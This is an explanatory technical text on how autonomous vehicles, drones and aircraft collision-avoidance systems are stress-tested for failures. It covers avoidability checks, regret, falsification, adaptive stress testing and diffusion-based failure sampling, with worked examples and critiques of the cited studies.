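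The danger becomes observable when the car ahead begins to brake harder than 2 m/s² and keeps doing so for 0.4 seconds. The program then allows a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds, during which the car under test keeps its original motion. The scene is avoidable if, from then on, there is a path within the car's physical limits that stays on the road and hits nobody. (Being struck from behind does not count against the car.)

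The program computes this path using the other car's future motion, which no driver can know. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check without foresight, in which the car only brakes in its lane after the delay. They applied it to scenes in which another car cuts in or brakes ahead. Of 400 attempts, 284 produced a valid scene, and braking at no more than 2 m/s² was enough to prevent a collision in all 284.

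They then tested two learned planners, neural networks that choose a car's path, on 100 generated scenes from each of two public datasets. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or drove off the road.

| Planner | Data collection | Failures in original scenes | Failures in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | nuScenes | 0% | 6% |
| Flow Planner | nuScenes | 2% | 17% |
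| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 4% | 18% |

Because the crashes were avoidable, the extra failures point to weaknesses in the planners. Many of the scenes were also quite mild. In the nuScenes scenes with a braking car ahead, the median deceleration needed to avoid a crash was 0.5 m/s², which is light braking. Zeng and colleagues then made the car ahead brake to a stop, close enough that the car under test would need more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. The median deceleration needed to avoid a crash rose to 2 m/s², and Flow Planner's failures rose from 13% to 42% on the same cases. Diffusion Planner's rose only from 8% to 11%. The number of valid scenes fell from 73 to 64 per 100 attempts, because making a scene harder leaves less margin before a crash becomes unavoidable.

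The study does not estimate how probable its scenes are. On nuScenes, the program's alterations roughly doubled the difference between the altered cars' accelerations and those in recorded driving. The planners received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of camera images, so the tests did not cover how the scenes would look to a sensor.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly targets situations that are possible to survive but beyond the ability of the controller under test. An adversarial vehicle learns by trial and error to create them, using two scores computed at every moment. A small neural network produces the first, which predicts how close the tested car is to a crash. The second measures whether escape is still physically possible. While it is, training rewards the adversary for increasing the danger. When the escape score falls below a threshold, or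 is about to, training rewards the adversary for making escape possible again.

The escape score starts from braking distances. Suppose a car at speed v₁ follows one at speed v₂, and their greatest decelerations are a₁ and a₂. If both brake fully, the gap between them must be at least

d = max[ v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂), (v₁ − v₂)²/(2(a₁ − a₂)) ]

The first term compares the places where the two cars stop. The second covers a collision while both are still moving, and it applies only when the car behind is faster and can brake harder. If the car behind is travelling at 30 metres per second, the car in front at 20, and both brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 31 metres. The score also allows for swerving if there is enough time to move aside.

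This calculation assumes that the car behind reacts instantly. With the 0.6-second delay that Zeng and colleagues allow, it would travel another 18 metres before braking and would need a gap of 49 metres. If there were no room to swerve, a 40-metre gap would be enough for a car that reacts instantly but too short for one with the delay. Some failures that Ruan and colleagues classify as avoidable may therefore be unavoidable for any controller that needs time to process its sensor readings.

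They tested the method on eight types of traffic situation with three simple learned controllers. The generated scenes caused collisions in 89% of runs, compared with 83% for the next-best generator. Further training on the scenes reduced one controller's collision rate on new routes from 85% to 7%. These controllers are weak, since each receives only four numbers, one of which indicates whether a vehicle is in front. More capable systems did much better. In 100 left-turn scenes, the simple controller PPO crashed in 88% of runs, while CARLA's built-in Autopilot crashed in 11%.

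### Choosing tests by regret

The comparison between PPO and Autopilot suggests a graded version of avoidability, called regret. Regret is the gap between the controller's result and the best result that any controller could achieve in the same environment:

R(x) = f(x) − f*(x)

Here f(x) is the controller's chance of failure, as before, and f*(x) is the lowest chance that any controller could achieve. Regret is close to zero in easy environments, where nothing goes wrong, and in hopeless ones, where every controller fails. A tester who picks the environments with the highest regret therefore discards both.

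Suppose that the best possible drone controller would never fail in moderate gusts, would fail in 1% of strong gusts, and would always fail in extreme ones. With the frequencies from the earlier gust example, this gives:

| Gusts | This controller f(x) | Best possible f*(x) | Regret R(x) | Avoidable failures per million landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 90 |
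| Strong | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 396 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects extreme gusts, while regret selects strong gusts, where better control would help most. The best possible controller would prevent 486 of the 685 failures per million landings, but the other 199 would still happen.

In practice nobody knows f*(x), so testers have to estimate it. One way is to run a second controller in the same environments. The best possible controller does at least as well as the second one, so the first controller's regret is at least the difference between the two results. In the left-turn scenes, PPO's average regret was at least 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. None of the other six systems in the comparison had a lower collision rate than Autopilot, so testers cannot tell from the averages whether Autopilot could have avoided its crashes.

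A planner with knowledge of the future gives an upper limit instead. For example, the program that Zeng and colleagues use to find an escape path can find one where no real driver would, so comparing a controller with it can overstate regret.

Regret also depends on when the test begins. If a test starts with the car far too close to the one ahead, even the best controller may crash, in which case regret is zero. The controller under test might still be at fault, if its own driving would have put it in that position. Zeng and colleagues found that earlier caution helps. They trained Diffusion Planner on scenes from a comparison method in which the car keeps its distance from the first moment. When they increased that distance from 1 second of travel to 1.5, the planner's failures in critical scenes fell from 28.2% to 21.7%, although it also made slightly slower progress in ordinary traffic.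 Similarly, extreme gusts are hopeless for the drone only because the test starts with the landing. If the test started a few minutes earlier, a controller could avoid many of those crashes by waiting for calmer air.

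## Searching for the most likely failure

Falsification searches for any failure, while adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one. Both use the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next.

### Scoring how close a run came to failing

Falsification needs a requirement precise enough for a program to check. Testers often write it in signal temporal logic, the language that Zeng and colleagues used to describe traffic scenes. The landing drone, for example, might be required to spend the last two seconds within one metre of the pad's centre, descending no faster than two metres per second.

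A program computes a margin for each part of the requirement, here the limit minus the measured value, and combines the margins into a robustness score by fixed rules. It takes the smaller of two scores for "and", takes the larger for "or", and reverses the sign for "not". It takes the lowest score over the period for "always" and the highest for "eventually". The robustness score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a score of exactly zero as inconclusive, while Ghosh and colleagues count it as a violation.

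Suppose that a simulator gives these readings for one landing:

| Time before touchdown | Distance from centre | Margin | Descent speed | Margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.3 m | 0.7 | 1.7 m/s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 s | 0.6 m | 0.4 | 1.2 m/s | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 s | 0.8 m | 0.2 | 0.9 m/s | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The requirement joins its two parts with "and", so the program takes the smaller margin at each moment. The requirement must hold throughout, so the program takes the lowest of those three values, 0.2, as the score. An optimiser would adjust the wind to lower this score. If a slightly stronger gust left the drone 1.1 metres from the centre at touchdown, the score would be −0.1 and the search would have found a failure.

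The score compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects the search. If the tester divides each margin by its limit, the smallest margin changes from the position at touchdown (0.2 of the limit) to the descent speed two seconds earlier (0.15). The optimiser would then search for conditions that make the drone descend faster, although the landing is the same.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example from a standard benchmark. A simulated car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tester sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so the search covers ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 and scores about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores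 about −0.2. A pass-or-fail check would not show the optimiser that the first run came close to breaking the limit.

Taking minimums and maximums makes the score change abruptly in places, so most tools use optimisers that need only the score, not its slope. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a large language model, which received the signal names as well as the earlier scores. It needed fewer runs on average than existing tools for 14 of the benchmark's 21 requirements. For six requirements, it usually found a failure on the first run. A numerical optimiser has no earlier scores to use at that point, but a signal name such as "throttle" already suggests how to make a car go too fast.

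### Choosing the next run when runs are expensive

When each simulation is slow, it pays to think hard about which environment to try next. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model to all the scores so far. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score m(x) for every untried environment and a standard deviation σ(x) for the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is small near environments that the tester has already tried and large far away from them. The next run uses the environment with the lowest value of

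m(x) − κσ(x)

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose that κ is 2, that one gust has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that another has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The values are 0.2 and −0.1, so the tester tries the second gust. Its predicted score is safer, but the model knows so little about it that a failure is quite plausible.

A Gaussian process normally assumes that the score varies smoothly, but the minimums and maximums in the score make it non-smooth. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each part of the requirement and combined the models' lower bounds using the same rules as the score. They first tested this on a simple function, the larger of a sine and a cosine curve. With separate models, the search reached the true minimum in all 15 attempts, taking about five steps. With a single model, it took more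 than 35 steps and in five attempts never reached the minimum.

They also tested learned controllers on two standard simulated tasks. In one, a controller steers a robot arm to a target, and the tester can vary six numbers, including the target's position. The team repeated the test ten times with 200 runs per method. Using separate models consistently revealed more failures than using a single model or random testing. Random testing found no failures in three of the ten repetitions. In the other task, a car has to climb out of a valley. For one controller, the worst score averaged −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with a single model and −0.04 with random testing. However, using a single model revealed fewer failures than random testing, so using a badly fitting model can be worse than using no model.

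The method can also guarantee, with a probability chosen in advance, that no allowed environment causes a failure. It does so when the combined lower bound is above zero for every allowed environment. A finite number of black-box runs cannot normally establish this, and the guarantee depends on an assumed limit to how sharply each part of the score can vary. A neural network that switches abruptly between two behaviours might break that assumption, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell.

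### Turning the environment into an adversary

Falsification ignores the nominal distribution p(x), so it may return a failure that would hardly ever happen. General-purpose optimisers also treat a whole run as one long list of numbers and ignore how early disturbances affect what happens later. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems by treating the search as a Markov decision process.

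A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of making decisions one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. An agent chooses the actions and tries to maximize its total reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to do this by trial and error.

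In ordinary training, the agent would be the drone's controller. In adaptive stress testing, the agent is the environment. At each step t it sees the state sₜ and chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as the next second's gust or the next error in the position sensor. The controller under test is part of the simulator and reacts as it would in use. The whole sequence of disturbances makes up the environment x. The agent receives these rewards:

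- ln p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance, where p(xₜ | sₜ) is its probability in that state
- a bonus B if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the distance by which it missed

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every disturbance has a cost, and unlikely ones cost more. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the state, the probability of the whole environment is the product of the separate probabilities, and the costs add up to its logarithm:

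Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) = ln Π p(xₜ | sₜ) = ln p(x)

The total reward is therefore ln p(x) + B for a run that fails and ln p(x) − d for one that does not. Every failure earns the same bonus B, so the failing run with the highest reward is the one with the highest p(x), which is the most likely failure. B must be large enough that this run also scores higher than every run that does not fail. The distance d does not change which failure scores highest, but it helps the agent early on, before any run has failed, by penalizing runs less the closer they come to failure.

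### A three-step example

Suppose the drone's last three seconds decide the landing. In each second, the air is calm with probability 0.69, a moderate gust blows with probability 0.3, or a strong one blows with probability 0.01. All gusts push the same way. Every second, the controller first halves the drone's distance from the centre, then a moderate gust adds 0.6 metres or a strong one adds 1.2 metres. The landing fails if the drone ends up more than a metre from the centre.

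Three moderate gusts put the drone at 0.6 metres, then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and finally 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, which is a failure. The table compares this sequence with five of the other 26, using a bonus of 10:

| Gusts | Final distance | Probability p(x) | ln p(x) | Bonus or −d | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm, calm | 0 m | 0.329 | −1.11 | −1 | −2.11 |
| Calm, moderate, moderate | 0.9 m | 0.062 | −2.78 | −0.1 | −2.88 |
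| Moderate, moderate, moderate | 1.05 m | 0.027 | −3.61 | +10 | 6.39 |
| Calm, calm, strong | 1.2 m | 0.0048 | −5.35 | +10 | 4.65 |
| Strong, calm, calm | 0.3 m | 0.0048 | −5.35 | −0.7 | −6.05 |
| Strong, strong, strong | 2.1 m | 0.000001 | −13.82 | +10 | −3.82 |

The most likely failure in the table is the run of three moderate gusts. A worst-case search would have returned three strong gusts, which are 27,000 times less probable. The order of events also matters. A strong gust in the last second causes a failure, but the controller has time to recover from the same gust two seconds earlier.

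Without the bonus, a run with three moderate gusts would score −3.61 and a calm landing −2.11, so the agent would learn not to disturb the drone. In this example, any bonus above 1.5 is enough to reverse that ranking. Someone testing a real controller does not know the probability of the most likely failure in advance, so the safe choice is a very large bonus, or a very large penalty for runs that end without failure.

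### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The team received the software as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the agent could not observe sₜ. Instead, the agent chose seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

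The search itself used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in programs that play board games. It builds a tree in which each branch is one choice of disturbance, and after every run it updates the estimated total reward of the branches it followed. At each fork, it picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's estimated reward, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has seldom tried. From time to time the search also adds a new branch.

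The team began with 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a model of American air traffic based on radar records and chosen because they were likely to bring the aircraft close together. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, after five seconds for the first and three for later ones. The agent controlled what they did when they were not following an instruction. After 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, random testing found none.

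The starting positions and the search both favoured collisions, so neither 18% nor 25% estimates how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic. A later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, across nearly six million simulated with the same traffic model.

The examples were more useful to the developers than the counts. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb sent what was now the lower aircraft towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and had to follow the same vertical rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other cases were much less informative, such as one in which a pilot suddenly dived at a passing aircraft too late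 for any warning to help.

The team also searched for encounters in which only one system failed, by running two simulators side by side and rewarding the agent for a failure in one and a safe outcome in the other. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in total. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these, and only TCAS failed in 39 runs from a reversed search of the same size. Runs from the same start are often similar, so the number of starting positions is a fairer comparison. ACAS X alone failed from 10 and TCAS alone from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it warns later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The results became part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the American standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

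### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2018) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians walk across. At every step, the agent sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians' positions and speeds. A standard formula for following traffic controlled the car, rather than a learned controller. The researchers changed the formula so that the car treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

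The team compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. They measured the cost by counting simulator steps:

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
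| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues conclude that the neural network needs less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but this held in only two of the three scenarios. In the other, it needed 43% as many. The tree search figures are also totals for 100 searches, which the team considered necessary for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second scenario, far fewer than the neural network needed. However, the network's collisions scored better in all three scenarios, partly because tree search could not reduce unnecessary sensor errors to zero.

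A less likely collision can score higher than a more likely one, because the team replaced the log-probability in the reward with −ln(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. Under the normal distribution they assumed, four disturbances with M = 1 are about 400 times as likely as one with M = 4 and three with M = 0, yet they score lower, at −2.8 compared with −1.6. The search therefore tended to favour sudden jolts over small, persistent disturbances, even where the small ones were more likely.

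The second scenario exposed a weakness in the car, which reacted too late to a pedestrian who simply kept walking, because it had ignored them until they entered the road. The remedy is for the car to track people on the pavement too. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, which gave the developers nothing to fix.

### Collisions that the controller could not prevent

The reward in adaptive stress testing is the same no matter who causes the collision, so the agent gets no extra reward for finding collisions the car could have avoided. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) ran the standard method on a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians and found 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped.

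Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel got the same result in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, which tested the navigation software of a small self-driving passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. Most of the failures they found were other vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still, so they redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving. The search found failures in 9% of 50,000 runs when the agent could see the simulator's state, and in 8.1% when it could only choose seeds, so hiding the state made little difference.

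Requiring the ferry to be moving is a crude test of blame. In one of the remaining failures, a vessel travelling at 4.6 metres per second turned towards the ferry seven seconds before they met. The ferry cannot exceed 1.2 metres per second, can change its speed but not its course, and updates its information about other vessels every four seconds, so it may have been unable to avoid the failure. The rule can also exclude real faults, such as stopping in a ship's path.

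Corso, Du and colleagues used a more detailed test of blame, based on driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules define a minimum safe distance ahead and to the side. When both distances are too short, the rules specify a proper response, such as braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity for a person in front. If the danger comes from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards it. A collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. If the run ends without such a failure, the penalty depends on the fraction of the run in which the car responded improperly, instead of on the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

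The team trained one agent with the standard reward and one with the new reward, and drew 1,000 runs from each. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. The improper behavior in every collision follows from the new definition, but the experiment shows that the agent can still find collisions under a stricter rule. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

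This reply is only as good as the rules for assigning blame. The rules judge only what the car does once a collision is imminent, so they count a car that approaches a crowded crossing too fast and then brakes hard as having responded properly. They also count a late response as improper without applying Zeng and colleagues' test of avoidability, which checks whether a better response would have prevented the collision.

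Changing the reward can also make the adversary behave more naturally. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used the reward to discourage abrupt course changes by the ships that their agent steers towards the vessel under test. The agent receives only part of the simulator's state, so they gave it a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. They trained it on many traffic situations instead of starting a new search for each, and could also use it to test a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

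### Finding the same failure again

Once a search for the single highest reward has found a good failure, it isn't rewarded for finding different kinds, and each further improvement makes the same kind slightly more probable. Corso, Du and colleagues therefore added a bonus for failures that differ from earlier ones. Their program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and gives a larger bonus when the average distance between matching centres is larger.

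They tested it on the crossing with two cars and two pedestrians, with the same number of search steps as before:

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the standard search had missed, and both may indicate faults in the driving software. Pedestrians still caused 60% of the failures, because this experiment did not include the rules of blame. The team left combining the two changes for later work.

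Distance between paths is also an imperfect sign that two failures have different causes. A car that ignores pedestrians on the pavement can hit one at either end of the crossing, and the program would reward these as two different failures. Two collisions at the same spot would count as similar even if one came from a sensor error and the other from weak brakes. With the bonus, a sufficiently unusual failure can also score higher than a more probable one, so the search no longer looks only for the most likely failure.

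### Starting from a cheap simulator

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of runs, which can be too many for a simulator that models cameras, laser sensors and a car's full software. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first look for a failure in a simplified simulator that needs less computation, then adapt it to the detailed one.

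The backward algorithm uses a single example of a failure in the fast simulator to find one in the slow simulator. The agent starts in the slow simulator ten steps before the end of the example and learns to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until the agent can cause the failure from the beginning. The agent does not have to copy the example exactly, so it can allow for differences between the simulators. If the starting point moves earlier five times in a row without a collision, the program discards the example as a product of the fast simulator's errors.

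The team tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian, using pairs of simulators that differed in one respect. The table gives the number of steps in the more detailed simulator before the first failure:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search | New agent | Agent from the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
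| No filter for sensor errors | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No laser-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The method saves many detailed simulation steps, but the low-fidelity steps also take computing time. In the test without a filter, the first search took 112,000 low-fidelity steps to save 26,200 detailed ones with a new agent, which is worthwhile only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about a quarter of the computing time of a detailed one. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps and ten hours, after 265,450 low-fidelity steps. The car in that test still used the simple traffic-following formula, and the team did not run a direct search for comparison.

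Reusing the agent from the low-fidelity simulator was the fastest option when it worked, but in some other trials it found no failure while a new agent did. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer recommend trying the old agent first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

Searching in a low-fidelity simulator first reduces computation, but it doesn't stop the search from returning failures the controller didn't cause, or the same failure repeatedly. If a pedestrian walks into a stopped car in the low-fidelity simulator, the search agent will learn to reproduce that collision in the high-fidelity one. Starting from a known failure also biases the search against failures that the low-fidelity simulator cannot produce, such as those caused by a camera it does not model. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer accept this bias when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but warn that it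 could lead a tester to seriously underestimate the total failure rate.

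## Sampling many different failures

A developer who sees only one failure may repair only that one. Suppose gusts push the landing drone east and west equally often, and three moderate gusts in either direction make it miss the pad. A search for the most likely failure needs to return only one of these sequences, say the eastward one. If the developer then makes the controller lean west in the last three seconds, eastward gusts no longer make the drone miss the pad, but westward gusts do so more often than before, so the overall failure rate might not fall at all.

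A large sample from the failure distribution would include both kinds, in the same proportions as in use. It would also indicate what share of failures each repair would prevent. If 70% of the sampled failures happen only because of a heavy parcel, fixing that problem would remove about 70% of all failures.

The exact way to draw such a sample is to test at random and keep the failures, which takes a very long time. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. Collecting about 1,000 failures took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then used the sample to check a method that learned to generate failures from only 100,000 runs.

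### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. Most people know the technique from image generators. During training, a program takes a real example x₀ and adds random noise to it in K small steps:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ zₖ

Here zₖ is fresh random noise and βₖ sets how much noise the program adds at step k. After the last step, almost nothing of the original remains. The network learns to reverse one step at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a new example. In failure sampling, an example is a complete sequence of disturbances, such as the wind in every second of a landing. The network also receives a target score, so a tester can request a sequence that brings the drone within 20 centimetres of missing the pad.

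The method needs no existing collection of failures. It works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution p(x), run the controller on each, and score how close it came to failing. Train the network on these sequences and scores.
2. Set a threshold that separates the least safe runs, for example the worst 30%, from the rest.
3. Ask the network for new sequences, with target scores spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
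4. Run the controller on the new sequences, score the runs, and move the threshold to the worst 30% of them.
5. Retrain the network on all the sequences so far that score below the threshold, and return to step 3.

The rounds stop when the threshold reaches failure, at which point at least 30% of the new sequences make the controller fail. For the drone, the threshold might fall from 70 centimetres inside the pad's edge to 40, then to 15, then to zero. Delecki and colleagues spread the target scores because the network has seen few examples close to failure in the early rounds and would imitate them badly. On a simple test problem, the method needed four rounds with target scores and eight without them.

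After the first round, the network trains partly on its own output. If it generates too few westward gusts in one round, its training data for the next will also contain too few, and nothing in the procedure corrects the proportions. Its samples therefore only approximate the failure distribution, and a tester has to check how closely.

### How much of the variety it finds

Delecki and colleagues used two measures, coverage and density, to compare the generated failures with those from random testing. Coverage, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of random-test failures with at least one generated failure close by. Density measures how much the generated failures concentrate where random-test failures are common, and it can exceed 1.

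They also tested two older methods with the same number of runs: adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which here repeatedly fits two bell-shaped distributions to the least safe runs. The controllers were hand-written. In the lander task, the tester can add errors to two sensor readings at each of 200 steps, for a total of 400 numbers. In the second task, an F-16 fighter diving from 600 feet has to pull up by itself, and the errors consist of 1,200 numbers.

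| Task | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

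Stress testing made the lander fail most often, but its failures resembled only about 3% of the true ones. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the generator keeps producing one or a few kinds of failure and misses the rest. Low coverage is to be expected from stress testing, since it looks for a single most likely failure. The F-16 result is more surprising, because the team found no separate groups among the disturbances there, yet stress testing still missed most of the variety within what seems to be a single kind of failure.

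*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting conditions. A simulated car enters a crossroads from the south while a second vehicle arrives from one of four directions, and errors in the car's measurements of that vehicle cause collisions. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, controls both vehicles. The team checked its results against about 770 million random runs, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

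| Second vehicle comes from | Random runs that fail | Diffusion runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 757 per million | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| East | 92 per million | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| West | 22 per million | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| South | 1.5 per million | 21% | 0.80 |

The benefit of diffusion sampling varied with the direction the second vehicle came from. It found failures about 147,000 times as often as random testing when the vehicle came from the south, but only six times as often when it came from the north. When the vehicle came from the west, diffusion sampling missed more than half of the true variety of failures. Finding this out required random testing, which would take too many runs for a controller that fails very rarely.

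The team trained a separate network for each direction. A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), explains that they had first tried a single network, but failures from the north soon dominated its training data and it missed the others. The imbalance comes partly from the failure distribution itself. If the second vehicle is equally likely to come from any direction, a perfect sample of 1,000 failures would contain about 867 from the north, 106 from the east, 25 from the west and 2 from the south. A developer who wants to see every kind of failure has to divide the environments and sample each part separately.

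The follow-up also compressed each network to generate a sample in one step instead of 1,000, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For vehicles from the north, the share of samples that caused a failure rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. A tester who compared only failure rates would have preferred the compressed network, even though it had lost most of the variety.

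The fast version can run while the car drives. At each step, a new planner generates 200 possible sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 40 most dangerous, and steers the car as far as possible from the other vehicle's paths in those 40. In 130,000 runs, the planner had about 11 collisions, compared with about 29 for the standard formula. The experiment did not include a planner that avoids only the single most likely failure, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of failures.

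### A commercial truck

The controllers in those experiments were all simple. Warner and colleagues were the first to apply either adaptive stress testing or diffusion sampling to a commercial driving system, Torc Robotics' truck planner. The planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among possible paths, then refines the chosen path by numerical optimisation. The team treated it as a black box and used the cut-in scenario and position errors described earlier.

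Each search method had 1,000 training runs before its evaluation:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the 3/P rule it probably fails in fewer than 0.15% of runs under these conditions. Both searches found collisions within a few hundred runs, so they work even on a planner this reliable.

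The log-probabilities matter for interpreting the 94.6%. If they are natural logarithms, a difference of 1,380 means that the typical errors from diffusion sampling were about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as probable as those from stress testing. The comparison is rough, because the totals stop at the collision and longer runs usually have lower totals. Even so, stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, and here it found extremely unlikely ones. Its reward includes a large penalty for runs that end safely, which can outweigh the penalty for improbable errors.

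Tuning may account for part of the gap. In preliminary trials, two stress-testing setups that caused collisions in only 3% of runs had average log-probabilities of −1,186 and −1,885, much closer to the diffusion result. The low collision rate of diffusion sampling may also reflect its short training. Delecki and colleagues used 100,000 runs for the lander. One run of the truck simulation took about 47 seconds, so the same number would have taken 55 days.

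Diffusion sampling also produced ten near misses. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable according to the braking check described earlier, which leaves five that point to faults in the planner. Warner and colleagues report this check only for the diffusion runs, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 284 stress-testing collisions were avoidable. They describe the diffusion failures as more diverse, but nine collisions are a small sample for judging diversity. Coverage doesn't resolve this either, because random testing produced no failures for comparison.

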